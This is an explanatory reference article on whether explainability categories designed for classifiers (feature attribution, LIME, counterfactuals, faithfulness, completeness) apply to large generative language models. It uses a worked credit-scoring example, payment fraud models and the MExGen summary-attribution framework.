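# Do explanation categories built for classifiers apply to large generative models?

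## The question, and how generative models differ from classifiers

Research in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a given result. Developers may want an explanation when something goes wrong, regulators when they suspect discrimination, and loan applicants when a bank turns them down. Researchers developed most of the field's vocabulary when the typical system to explain was a classifier, a model that takes in a description of a case and returns a label. They sorted explanations into categories and set requirements, or desiderata, for a good one. Large language models return essays, summaries, code and, increasingly, sequences of actions, and researchers disagree about whether the older categories and requirements apply to these models.

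Two works show the range of opinion. In *Explainability for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the established division between local explanations, which concern one output, and global explanations, which concern the model's behaviour in general. They could do so partly because they treated next-word prediction as a form of classification. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) considered only the counterfactual explanation (a changed input that would have led to a different output) and argued that it must be rebuilt before it can apply to generative systems. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Much depends on what counts as the "output", and deciding that requires looking at how a language model produces text.

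### A label and a text

A classifier returns one of a set of answers that its designers fixed in advance. For example, a credit scorer takes an applicant's income, debts and requested loan, and returns "approve" or "refuse", or a single number that the bank compares with a threshold.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's example, the model is given the opening "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, the system draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling. If it draws "all", it adds that word to the opening and runs the model again on the longer text. Now "the"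 has a probability of 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. The system repeats these steps for each new token.

*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) formally defines a language model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. To generate text, the system repeatedly applies the function and draws a token until it draws a special stop token. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step. For "all the" it is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Each token depends on the input and every token the system has already produced, so a different first draw would have led to a different second distribution.

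The input text is the prompt. A user who types a question usually supplies only part of it. The system silently places a "system prompt" that sets the model's role and tone in front of the question, as Jurafsky and Martin describe in an earlier draft of the same textbook.

The same model can also act as a classifier. One can give it the unfinished statement that the sentiment of some sentence "is:", compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token, and take the higher. The network is unchanged, but there is now a single decision between two possible answers, which the older explanation methods can address. The approach of Zhao and colleagues fits this case best, and difficulties arise when the model continues writing.

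A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that its developers or others can then adapt or prompt to do many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. The term covers slightly more than generative models, since it includes BERT, a language model from 2018 that developers mostly turn into classifiers. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training, without simplifying the model. A person can read some models directly, such as a small decision tree. Nobody can read a large language model that way, so *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) places most of the explanation techniques used for these models in the post-hoc category.

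### The Stanford report of 2021

The term "foundation model" and the first clear statement of the problem both come from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report by researchers at Stanford University. In its interpretability section, John Hewitt, Armin Thomas and three co-authors separate three questions about such a model: what it can do, why it gave a particular output, and how it works inside.

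Their example is addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Users found that if they showed it a few sums of small numbers and then gave it a new one, it was very likely to give the right total. They could learn this much about *what* the model can do just by typing in prompts and reading the results. Asking *why* it gave a certain total means looking for causes in the data. The two numbers in the prompt may have mattered most, or examples of addition in the training text may have. Asking *how* means looking for the mechanism inside the network, and finding out whether it also adds other pairs of numbers and whether it performs addition or only correlates with it. If researchers found the mechanism and then saw it at work when the model solved word problems, they would have better grounds for predicting how the model handles quantities in general.

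A classifier's designer chooses its task, so the question of what the model can do hardly arises. For a foundation model, that question may be the hardest of the three. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict the next word, and it turned out to be able to write snippets of computer code that mostly worked.

This variety raises what the Stanford paper calls the "one model–many models" problem. A foundation model may behave like one model, using a limited set of general mechanisms across tasks. Or it may behave like many separate experts that share a network, in which case explaining how it translates French would help little in explaining how it does arithmetic. Models can fall between these extremes, and the more a model uses the same mechanisms across tasks, the more widely an explanation of one task applies to others.

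They therefore warn against inferring a model's general behaviour from one explanation. Suppose an explanation method marks the horizontal stroke as important when a network reads a handwritten 7. If the network only reads digits, inferring that it uses horizontal strokes to recognise all sevens, or even to tell digits apart, is a rough guess, but guesses of this kind have often proved useful. For a foundation model, the guess may fail on the next prompt, even a similar one. The report cites a finding that GPT-3's accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews differed depending on whether the prompt continued "Her sentiment towards the film was" or "My overall feeling was that the movie was".

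The film-review result shows that behaviour shifts with wording, but a single mechanism that is sensitive to wording could produce the same shift, and the report leaves open which it is. The report also offers, as a conjecture, that the parameters GPT-3 uses for arithmetic probably have little to do with those it uses for translation. It therefore does not establish that foundation models are many models in one. It does establish a weaker claim that is enough for present purposes, which is that a person who explains one output of such a model cannot assume that the explanation generalises and has to show that it does.

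Bommasani and colleagues also worried about post-hoc methods in general. Such a method is in effect a second model that describes the first, and its description can be wrong about what caused the behaviour. The explanation can then lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output. Classifiers have this problem too, but Bommasani and colleagues expected it to grow as models became more complex.

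### What the classifier setting took for granted

Behind the older categories stand at least six assumptions, which a credit scorer more or less satisfies and which open-ended generation removes or weakens.

A classifier chooses from a fixed set of outputs, so when a bank uses one to refuse a loan, the obvious alternative is approval. A generated text has no such obvious alternative. Even with only four possible tokens at each step, there would be 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different texts of ten tokens. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's specification page for its most capable model, lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens. Goethals and colleagues describe generative output as neither discrete nor one-dimensional. Calling it not discrete is a little loose, since a string of tokens is a discrete object, but there is no short list of alternative outputs and no single number that goes up or down. Somebody first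 has to decide which property of the text needs explaining, such as its hostile tone or a missing fact.

A loan classifier's input features, such as income and loan amount, each mean something alone, and an applicant can understand changing one without the other. A language model's input is split into tokens, which may be only parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words, including three for *Trägheit* (inertia), and a score for a third of a word tells a reader very little. One can group tokens into words, sentences or whole documents, but the explanation then depends on the grouping. The same words in a different order may also be a different request. If there is a hidden system prompt, the person asking for an explanation cannot see the whole input.

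A classifier makes one decision per input, whereas a language model writing a 300-token summary samples 300 tokens in sequence, each conditioned on the earlier ones. The 2023 survey's definition would allow each token choice to be treated as a small classification and explained separately. That would give 300 local explanations, many of which would point back to words the model had just produced. It is far from clear that these would together explain the summary.

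The Stanford paper concentrates on the assumption that a model has one task. A global explanation of a credit scorer describes how it scores credit. But for a model that translates, writes code and answers medical questions, "the model's behaviour in general" has no agreed boundary, and nobody has a complete list of the tasks.

A credit scorer normally gives the same application the same score each time, whereas language models vary by design because they sample their output. Goethals and colleagues point out that rerunning the same prompt may therefore produce the change in output that a counterfactual explanation attributes to a changed input. In theory, an operator can remove this variation by setting the "temperature", which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero, so that the system always picks the most probable token. In practice this has not been enough. Thinking Machines Lab's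 *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large open Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The texts varied because a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token the model picks. When the laboratory fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts came out identical, though in a speed test on a smaller model the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible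 RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent with a similar fix, and describes a way to set the random seed for each request so that sampled text repeats too. Whoever runs the servers can therefore make outputs repeatable by accepting slower processing. This solves only part of the problem, because a fixed seed reproduces one draw without showing whether that draw was typical of the model.

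Some methods for explaining classifiers need only inputs and scores, while others need the model's internals. A bank that builds its own scorer has access to all of these, but a company that rents a language model may have neither scores nor internals. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, instructs readers to drop any request for token probabilities unless the model's "reasoning effort" is "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra does not support. Astra's outside users can therefore read its text but cannot see how probable any token was or inspect the network. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, do not have this restriction, and most detailed explanation research needs either an open model or the developer's cooperation.

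Classifiers never met all six conditions perfectly. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, which individually have no more meaning than a word fragment, and researchers had to choose which image regions to explain long before they faced the same choice with prompts. Vendors have also kept classifiers secret. Still, most of the conditions held most of the time for classifiers, whereas all six can fail together for generative models.

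### Four questions to put to each category

When an assumption fails, a category that relied on it may need only a small repair, or it may lose its meaning. To tell which, we ask four questions about each category in the cases that follow. Is the thing it names still defined? Can anyone compute it? Can anyone check its faithfulness? Does it answer what the person asked? We chose these questions for this reference, and no source cited here uses them as a set.

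The contribution of an applicant's income to a credit score is defined because the score is a single number, but the contribution of one sentence in a prompt to an essay is undefined until someone chooses which feature of the essay to measure. Even then, computing it may be impractical without access to the model or enough computing power. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2023 that standard attribution methods, which score each part of the input by its contribution to the output, could demand substantial computing power on models with billions of parameters. A computed result may still be wrong about the model. The natural check is to change the input that the explanation identifies as important and see whether the output changes, but a single run with and without the change proves little because sampled text can vary even when the input stays the same.

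The last question is the easiest to forget, because an explanation can be well defined, practical to compute and faithful, and still not answer what a person wants to know. For example, someone whose complaint was left out of an automatic summary wants to know why it was left out, and an accurate account of why the fortieth token was "the" doesn't help her.

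## A credit scorer: the categories and requirements as they were built

Suppose a bank scores loan applications on three inputs: yearly income in thousands, the debt ratio (debts divided by yearly income) and the number of payments the applicant missed in the past two years. This scorer is invented, and small enough to check by hand:

log-odds of repayment = 0.5 + 0.03 × income − 4 × debt ratio − 0.8 × missed payments

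The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default. At 0, repayment and default are equally likely, and the bank approves anyone who scores 0 or above.

One applicant earns 40,000, owes 20,000 (a debt ratio of 0.5) and has missed one payment. Her score is 0.5 + 1.2 − 2.0 − 0.8 = −1.1, which corresponds to a repayment probability of about 0.25, so the bank refuses her a loan, and she asks why. The average applicant earns 50,000, has a debt ratio of 0.3 and has missed 0.25 payments. That gives a score of 0.6 and a probability of about 0.65, so the bank would approve the loan.

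### Contributions to the score

Feature attribution explains her score with one number per input. Each number is the change in score when her figure replaces the average applicant's, one input at a time, starting from the average applicant's score of 0.6. Her income changes the score by 0.03 × (40 − 50) = −0.3, her debt ratio by −4 × (0.5 − 0.3) = −0.8, and her missed payment by −0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = −0.6. The three changes add up to −1.7, which takes the score from 0.6 to her −1.1.

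These are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the inputs are the players and the score is the payoff. For any group S of inputs, let v(S) be the score one would expect on average if one knew only the inputs in S. The Shapley value of input i is the average change in v when i joins, over every order in which the inputs could join:

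φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. Three inputs can join in six orders. If the inputs are independent, knowing one reveals nothing about the others, so the unknown ones stay at their averages. The formula only adds its terms, so the debt ratio lowers the score by 0.8 in all six orders and there is nothing to average out.

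On the probability scale, the order does matter. With the unknown inputs held at the average applicant's values, adding the debt ratio first lowers the probability from 0.65 to 0.45, a drop of 0.20. Adding it last lowers the probability from 0.43 to 0.25, a drop of 0.18. The Shapley value is about −0.19. So even with a credit scorer, somebody has to choose which number to explain, though here the choice changes little.

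Lundberg and Lee proposed this use of Shapley values, under the name SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They proved that among methods that split a score into a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the output (local accuracy), an absent input gets zero (missingness), and an input's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are (consistency). The theorem did a lot for SHAP's reputation, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the solution is unique only once v is fixed, and that the theorem leaves the choice of v open.

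### Counterfactuals, past cases and simpler models

One counterfactual for the applicant is a debt ratio of 0.225 with everything else the same, which would have given her a score of 0. Another is no missed payment and a debt ratio of 0.425, which would also have given her a 0. Removing the missed payment alone would not have been enough, because her score would have been −0.3.

The bank could instead show her similar past cases. If the scorer is well calibrated, about one in four past borrowers with figures like hers repaid, and seeing those records may mean more to her than a probability. But the bank has to decide how to measure similarity. If it compares the raw numbers, an income difference of 1,000 counts as much as a missed payment. Someone with her income, one missed payment and a debt ratio of 0.1 then looks closer to her than someone who earns 42,000 and matches her otherwise. Yet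 the first person scores 0.5 and gets the loan, while the second scores −1.04. The scorer also doesn't look up past cases when it scores a new one, so this kind of explanation can describe its data well but be a poor account of how it calculates a score.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a simple model around one decision. It creates many variants of the application, runs the scorer on each, gives more weight to the variants closest to the original, and fits a simple substitute, or surrogate, to the results. Formally it looks for the surrogate g that minimises

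L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g imitates the scorer f near the applicant x, πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω penalizes complexity in g. In the version *MeLIME* (2020) describes, g is a weighted sum and Ω limits it to at most K inputs.

LIME would recover the bank's own weights if it were applied to the log-odds, because the scorer already computes them as a weighted sum. If it were applied to the probability, it would find a slope for the debt ratio of about −0.75 near the refused applicant and about −0.92 near the average one. Each slope is accurate near the applicant where it was fitted. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) presents this local accuracy as the point of the method, since a surrogate can be faithful around one case even when no simple model could imitate the whole model.

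Choosing the size of the neighbourhood is harder, and *CLIMAX* (2023) names it as a challenge for LIME. Suppose the bank reveals only "approve" or "refuse", and LIME varies the applicant's income by up to 5,000 and her debt ratio by up to 0.1 but leaves the missed payment unchanged. The best of these variants scores −0.55, so the bank would refuse them all and the surrogate would indicate that neither input matters. The user also has to tell LIME how to divide numeric inputs into intervals, as *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME* (2018) notes. If one interval covers debt ratios from 0.2 to 0.6, the explanation cannot show that lowering hers from 0.5 to 0.225 would have got her the loan.

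This scorer's weights show how it treats applicants in general, which none of the above does. A missed payment counts against an applicant as much as a debt ratio 0.2 higher or a yearly income about 26,700 lower. For a scorer that nobody can read, a common substitute is to compute each feature's contribution for many applicants and average the absolute values, because contributions measured from the average would otherwise cancel out across the population. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) takes this general approach, building from local explanations towards a global understanding.

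### The axes

An explanation taxonomy sorts such methods by their properties. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, merged the schemes of more than 50 earlier surveys. They mention two properties as already well known. One is portability, which is whether a method needs access to the model's internals, and the other is whether its explanations are local or global. The other two properties in the usual set are whether explanations are post-hoc or built in and what form the result takes. In the credit example, the four properties are as follows.

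| Explanation | Post-hoc or built-in | Local or global | What it needs | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The formula itself | Built-in | Global | The weights | Weights |
| Shapley contributions | Post-hoc | Local | Scores for trial applications, data on typical applicants | A number per input |
| Counterfactual | Post-hoc | Local | Decisions on trial applications | A changed application |
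| Similar past cases | Post-hoc | Local | The bank's records | Examples |
| LIME | Post-hoc | Local | Scores for trial applications | A small surrogate model |
| Average size of contributions | Post-hoc | Global | Contributions for many applicants | A ranking of inputs |

The access column describes how someone computes an explanation, and different kinds of access may produce the same explanation. The contributions above came directly from the weights, but anyone who could submit enough trial applications would have found the same numbers without seeing the weights.

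### What a good explanation has to do

Faithfulness is easy to test here. If the applicant's debt ratio is changed to the average, her score rises by 0.8, as the ratio's contribution implies. Now suppose a clerk tells her that the bank refused her because she recently changed jobs. Many people would believe this, since lenders do care about steady work, but it cannot be true because the formula has no input for employment. The explanation is unfaithful but has plausibility, the degree to which an explanation makes sense to its reader. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. If an error in the data had given missed payments a positive weight, the faithful explanation would be that missing a payment raised her score. Nobody would find that plausible, but the bank's developers would need to know it.

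An explanation is complete if it accounts for the whole result. The three contributions do, since they add up to −1.7, but "your debt ratio was too high" covers only 0.8 of that, less than half. *Machine Learning approach for Credit Scoring* (2020) applied LIME to a credit scorer made of boosted decision trees and described LIME as complete too, on the grounds that its individual impacts sum to the total impact. This is hard to reconcile with Lundberg and Lee's theorem. LIME's contributions add up to the surrogate's prediction, which may differ from the scorer's output by the surrogate's fitting error.

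Minimality requires that an explanation contain no more than it needs, which conflicts with completeness. An explanation that names only the debt ratio and the missed payment is shorter but leaves 0.3 unexplained. For counterfactuals, minimality means the smallest change, and people can disagree about which change is smaller. One of the two counterfactuals above changes a single input by 0.275, while the other changes two inputs but moves the debt ratio by only 0.075.

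Robustness means that a small change in the application or the model should not overturn the explanation. Suppose the bank refits its scorer on newer data and the constant falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The contributions stay the same, because the constant affects the applicant and the average equally, but the counterfactual no longer holds. If she had spent a year bringing her debt ratio down to 0.225, she would now score −0.1, and the bank would refuse her again. This follows from minimality, since the smallest sufficient change always ends on the approval line. A target of 0.2 would still have been enough for approval after the refit.

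An explanation is actionable if the person can act on it. To reach a ratio of 0.225 on her present income, she would have to repay 11,000 of her 20,000 debt. She can't undo a missed payment, but it will eventually drop out of the two-year window, and then repaying 3,000 would be enough. The less direct counterfactual may therefore be the better advice, as long as someone tells her about the window, which isn't in the formula. The contributions are faithful and complete, but they don't give her a target.

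### Where correct explanations disagree

Explanations of the scorer can contradict each other, even though it is about as favourable a case as one could find. Every category is defined, and anyone can compute the results by hand and check them against the formula.

One common way to explain a weighted sum is to multiply each weight by the applicant's own value. Her income then contributes 0.03 × 40 = +1.2, her debt ratio −2.0 and her missed payment −0.8. With the constant of 0.5 these add up to −1.1, so this account is as complete as the Shapley one. But income counts in her favour here and against her in the Shapley account, which also ranks it below the missed payment instead of above. Both accounts are correct, but the product measures her income from zero, while the Shapley value measures it from the average applicant's income. The two agree only if the bank adjusts every input so that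 its average is zero.

Correlated inputs cause a deeper ambiguity. The calculation assumed independence, but people with heavy debts tend to miss payments. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) defines v through conditional expectations, so knowing one input changes the expected values of the others. Suppose the bank's applicants with a debt ratio of 0.5 have missed one payment on average, and those with one missed payment have an average debt ratio of 0.35. For simplicity, assume income is unrelated to both. If the debt ratio joins before the missed payment, it also sets the expected number of missed payments to one, and lowers the score by 1.4. If it joins afterwards, it lowers the score by 0.6. Its Shapley value is the average, −1.0. The missed payment lowers the score by 0.8 if it joins first and by nothing if it joins second, for an average of −0.4.

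For the same refusal, one definition of v therefore gives contributions of −0.8 and −0.6, and the other gives −1.0 and −0.4. The first pair describes how the formula uses its inputs. The second also reflects how the inputs are related in the bank's population, so even an input the formula ignores can receive a contribution. A developer checking the formula wants the first pair, while someone asking what the bank could have predicted from the applicant's debts alone may want the second.

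Counterfactuals have the same problem. With the debt ratio held at 0.5, the applicant would need an income of about 76,700. But her debt ratio is her debt divided by her income, so it falls as her income rises. If her debts stay at 20,000, an income of about 56,900 is enough. An algorithm that varies each input independently would give her a target almost 20,000 too high.

### A language model as the explainer

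Numbers such as −0.8 mean little to most borrowers, so lenders that must give reasons for a refusal have to put those numbers into words. A language model can do this. The explanation is then generated text, but it still explains one score from one classifier, so all the categories above apply. The attribution may misdescribe the scorer, or the text may misdescribe the attribution.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested whether language models can relay an attribution and whether they can explain a model without one. They used 39,239 loans made through LendingClub, an American online lender, between 2007 and 2011, with 24 inputs each. They trained two scorers to predict default: a logistic regression, the same type of model as the invented scorer, and boosted decision trees. They ranked the inputs by weight times value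 for the regression and by SHAP for the trees.

In one experiment, three language models received the finished ranking for each of 500 loans and were told to copy it. One of the 3,000 outputs contained a mistake: Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed delinquencies in the past two years to delinquencies in the past two months. In the other experiment, the models saw only the borrower's figures and the predicted probability of default, and had to name the four inputs that mattered most. The table gives the average share of the true top four that the models named, first without examples and then with two worked examples in the prompt.

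| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | Boosted trees, no examples | Boosted trees, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.204 |

Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would score 4/24, or about 0.167. Without examples, the best results were slightly better than chance, and three of the six were well below it. This is to be expected, because the language models had no access to the scorers and could not run them on trial applications. They relied instead on general knowledge about which borrowers default, which produces plausible reasons, but whether those match a particular scorer is partly luck. A newer language model might guess better, but it would still be guessing. The two examples helped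 more with the logistic regression. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because its contributions follow a more uniform pattern from borrower to borrower.

Geng and colleagues conclude that lenders can use language models to put existing attributions into words but should not use them in place of attribution methods. Their evidence is good for the second claim but thinner for the first, because the experiment tested copying. The language models returned lists of input names, without the sentences, directions of effect and causal claims that a refusal letter needs. A letter could name the right four inputs in the right order and still wrongly tell the applicant that her income helped her application.

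### Payment models whose inputs have no names

Stripe, which processes online payments, announced in May 2025 that it had built a foundation model for payments, trained on tens of billions of transactions, to capture "hundreds of subtle signals" that its specialised models could not. Emily Sands, the company's head of data and AI, explained how it works in *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The model turns each payment, together with the recent history of the card, the device and the merchant, into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places similar payments close together. Small classifiers then use the embedding to flag payments that look fraudulent. For card testing, in which criminals try out stolen cards with tiny charges, Sands said the detection rate at large merchants rose from 59 to 97 percent, a relative increase that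 matches the 64 percent improvement in the announcement.

The output is still a score, so each input's contribution to it is still defined. One could compute, for example, that the 212th number in the embedding raised the fraud score by 0.4. But that number doesn't correspond to a named feature, so the answer is no use to someone asking why Stripe blocked a payment. Project Vail's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* concludes that one can no longer point to a specific feature, such as too many transactions.

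LIME's original paper separated the features a model uses from the representation used to explain its output to people. A text classifier may run on embeddings, while LIME deletes whole words and measures how the score changes. The same method works for payments if we delete a past transaction or blank out the IP address and then score the payment again. It works less well when the evidence is a pattern. Sands described an attack of about 200 nearly identical requests, one roughly every 40 seconds. Deleting any one leaves about 199, so the score should hardly change, and the explanation gives each request almost no weight even though together they triggered the alarm. Somebody has to know to delete them as a group, which requires knowing much of the explanation in advance.

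Stripe's scores had become harder to explain before this model existed. Its engineer Ryan Drapeau wrote in Stripe's *How we built it*, in 2023, that moving from simpler models to deep neural networks made it harder to tell merchants why a payment got its score, and that the company accepted this in exchange for better detection. According to Stripe's current documentation, *Risk insights*, merchants can still look up named risk factors, such as whether the cardholder's name matches the email address. They can also see other payments from the same card, customer or IP address, which is explanation by similar cases.

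For some of its newer warnings, the company has the foundation model generate the reasons, such as "gibberish email" or a concentration of payments on one device. Sands said that these often have no ground truth, so a separate language model judges whether the label fits the payment and others like it. This tests whether the description is true of the payments but not whether it is faithful, since a true description can name something that had no influence on the score.

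Credit scoring is moving the same way. *CADENCE* (2026) describes PRAGMA, a model pre-trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million customers and then adapted to several tasks, including credit scoring. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports that using learned embeddings of people's transactions to predict credit default improved the standard measure of ranking accuracy by 1.25 percent, and that the system was deployed to more than 100 million users. A borrower who gets a low score from such a model has a few years of purchases to discuss instead of a debt ratio of 0.5, and someone has to group those purchases first, as with the tokens of a prompt.

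The input may include more than the customer's own purchases. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud model at the payment company Ant International that combines named transaction fields, payment histories and a graph of connections between users. In the part of a live trial where the competing models' scores decided which payments to stop, the chargeback rate (the rate of payments reversed after a dispute) was 28 percent lower than with regularly refitted boosted trees. The company measured this itself and has not published the full architecture. Part of each score comes from a user's links to other accounts, so a counterfactual for a blocked customer might require a change in somebody else's behaviour, which she cannot bring about and which the company may not be free to describe to her.

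## A generated summary: which parts of the input produced it

The borrower's income could contribute −0.3 to her credit score because the scorer had produced a number. If a language model summarises a news report as "Bridge closed until Friday" and a reader asks which sentences of the report produced that summary, feature attribution has only four words to work with and no score. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) extends LIME and SHAP to this case with a framework called MExGen. As with the credit scorer, MExGen changes parts of the input, reruns the model and records how much the output changes. It adds a way to express that change as a number, and some ways to limit the computation the reruns need when the input is long.

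### Turning a summary into a number

A scalarizer is a function that turns a generated text into one number, so that attribution methods have something to explain. If the model's token probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log-probability of the original summary:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the input, perhaps with parts removed, and y₁ to y_ℓ are the ℓ tokens of the original summary, which stays fixed. The procedure feeds this summary back to the model one token at a time and records the probability the model assigns to each next token, given the altered report. Removing a sentence that mattered makes the summary less probable. For an output of one token, the formula reduces to the log-probability of a class, which researchers were already explaining in text classifiers.

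Say that sentence 1 of the (invented) report says that inspectors closed the bridge after finding a crack, and sentence 2 says that engineers expect to reopen the bridge on Friday. The model gives the four tokens of the summary these probabilities:

| Input | "Bridge" | "closed" | "until" | "Friday" | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole report | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.383 |
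| Without sentence 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −1.034 |
| Without sentence 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.586 |

A sentence's score is the drop in the last column when that sentence is removed, which is 0.65 for sentence 1 and 0.20 for sentence 2. On this measure, sentence 1 matters about three times as much. But a commuter may only care where the date came from. For the token "Friday" alone, removing sentence 1 lowers the log-probability by 0.18 and removing sentence 2 lowers it by 0.69, so the order reverses. Both calculations are correct, but they explain different aspects of the summary.

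The same thing happens with real models. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes tools for explaining generated text in Captum, an open-source explanation library. In its example, the prompt says that Dave lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and is a lawyer, and the continuation gives his interests as "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". Palm Coast scored +1.08 for playing golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These scores add up to about −0.07, so a reader who saw only the total would conclude that the city hardly mattered, even though it had strong and opposite effects on golf and hiking.

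Captum also accepts a target text that the model did not write. For the woman whose complaint was missing from a summary, one possible approach is to add the complaint to the summary and look for the parts of the input that made this version less probable than the actual one. She has to write the missing sentence herself, so the result will depend somewhat on her wording.

Many commercial models return only text. For these, MExGen has the model write a new summary from the altered report and measures how similar the new summary is to the original one. One scalarizer compares the embeddings of the two summaries. Another, BERTScore, matches their tokens by meaning in context. A third uses a second language model to compute how probable the original summary is given the new one, and a fourth uses a model trained to predict whether one text implies another. Users may also be limited to these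 methods when an interface reveals only the few most probable tokens, because after a sentence is removed from the report, a token from the original summary may no longer be among them.

The two kinds of scalarizer can fail in opposite ways. Suppose that removing a sentence makes the model write "Bridge shut until Friday". The probability of "closed" falls, so the log-probability changes even though the meaning is the same. If the model instead writes "Bridge closed until Monday", a general similarity score may barely change, even though the one fact the commuter needed is now different. A text-only scalarizer also relies on a second model, so anything that model fails to detect will be missing from the explanation.

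### Cutting up the input

Unlike a credit application, a report doesn't come divided into inputs, so MExGen splits it into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. It does this with software that analyses grammar, so that no unit is a fragment of a word, such as a third of *Trägheit*. In the experiments, phrases had at most ten words. The user can exempt parts from scoring, such as the fixed wording of a prompt template or the question in a question-answering task.

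More units mean more reruns. Exact Shapley values for a report of 30 sentences would need the model's score for every possible subset of sentences, which is 2³⁰, or more than a billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore use three methods whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of units:

- Leave-one-out removes each sentence once, for 30 altered reports.
- C-LIME fits a weighted sum to altered reports, as LIME does, but uses ten of them per unit, so 300 here, and changes at most three units at a time. LIME by default uses thousands, however short the text is.
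- L-SHAP computes something like a Shapley value for each sentence, but only varies it together with up to two of its nearest neighbours, on the assumption that distant sentences interact little.

MExGen first scores the sentences. It then splits up to three high-scoring ones into phrases, leaves the others whole, and scores everything again. If each sentence has six phrases, the second pass has 45 units instead of the 180 that a full split would give. But MExGen can miss relevant phrases, because it never splits a sentence that scores low in the first pass, and a sentence can score low just because another one repeats it.

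### What the tests measured

To check the scores, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring units first and recorded how fast the model's output moved away from the original. The area under this curve, up to the first 20 percent of tokens, is higher if the explanation found the parts that mattered. For summaries, they used 100 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail. They also used 200 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The comparison method was PartitionSHAP, the standard choice for text in the SHAP software.

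| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The advantage over PartitionSHAP is large with DistilBart and small elsewhere. The paper claims that C-LIME beats all the other methods on every model and dataset, but in its figures L-SHAP matches C-LIME on one DistilBart test and clearly beats it on the other. Leave-one-out also comes surprisingly close to the more elaborate methods with DistilBart, which suggests that much of the gain there came from splitting the text at sensible places. With Flan-UL2, however, leave-one-out does worse than even PartitionSHAP.

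Each figure in the table comes from judging an explanation by the same scalarizer that produced it. The test can therefore show that an explanation predicts how deletions change the chosen number, but not whether that number was the right one to explain. When the researchers used one scalarizer to produce an explanation and another to judge it, explanations based on log-probability held up best, and the researchers recommend log-probability wherever it is available.

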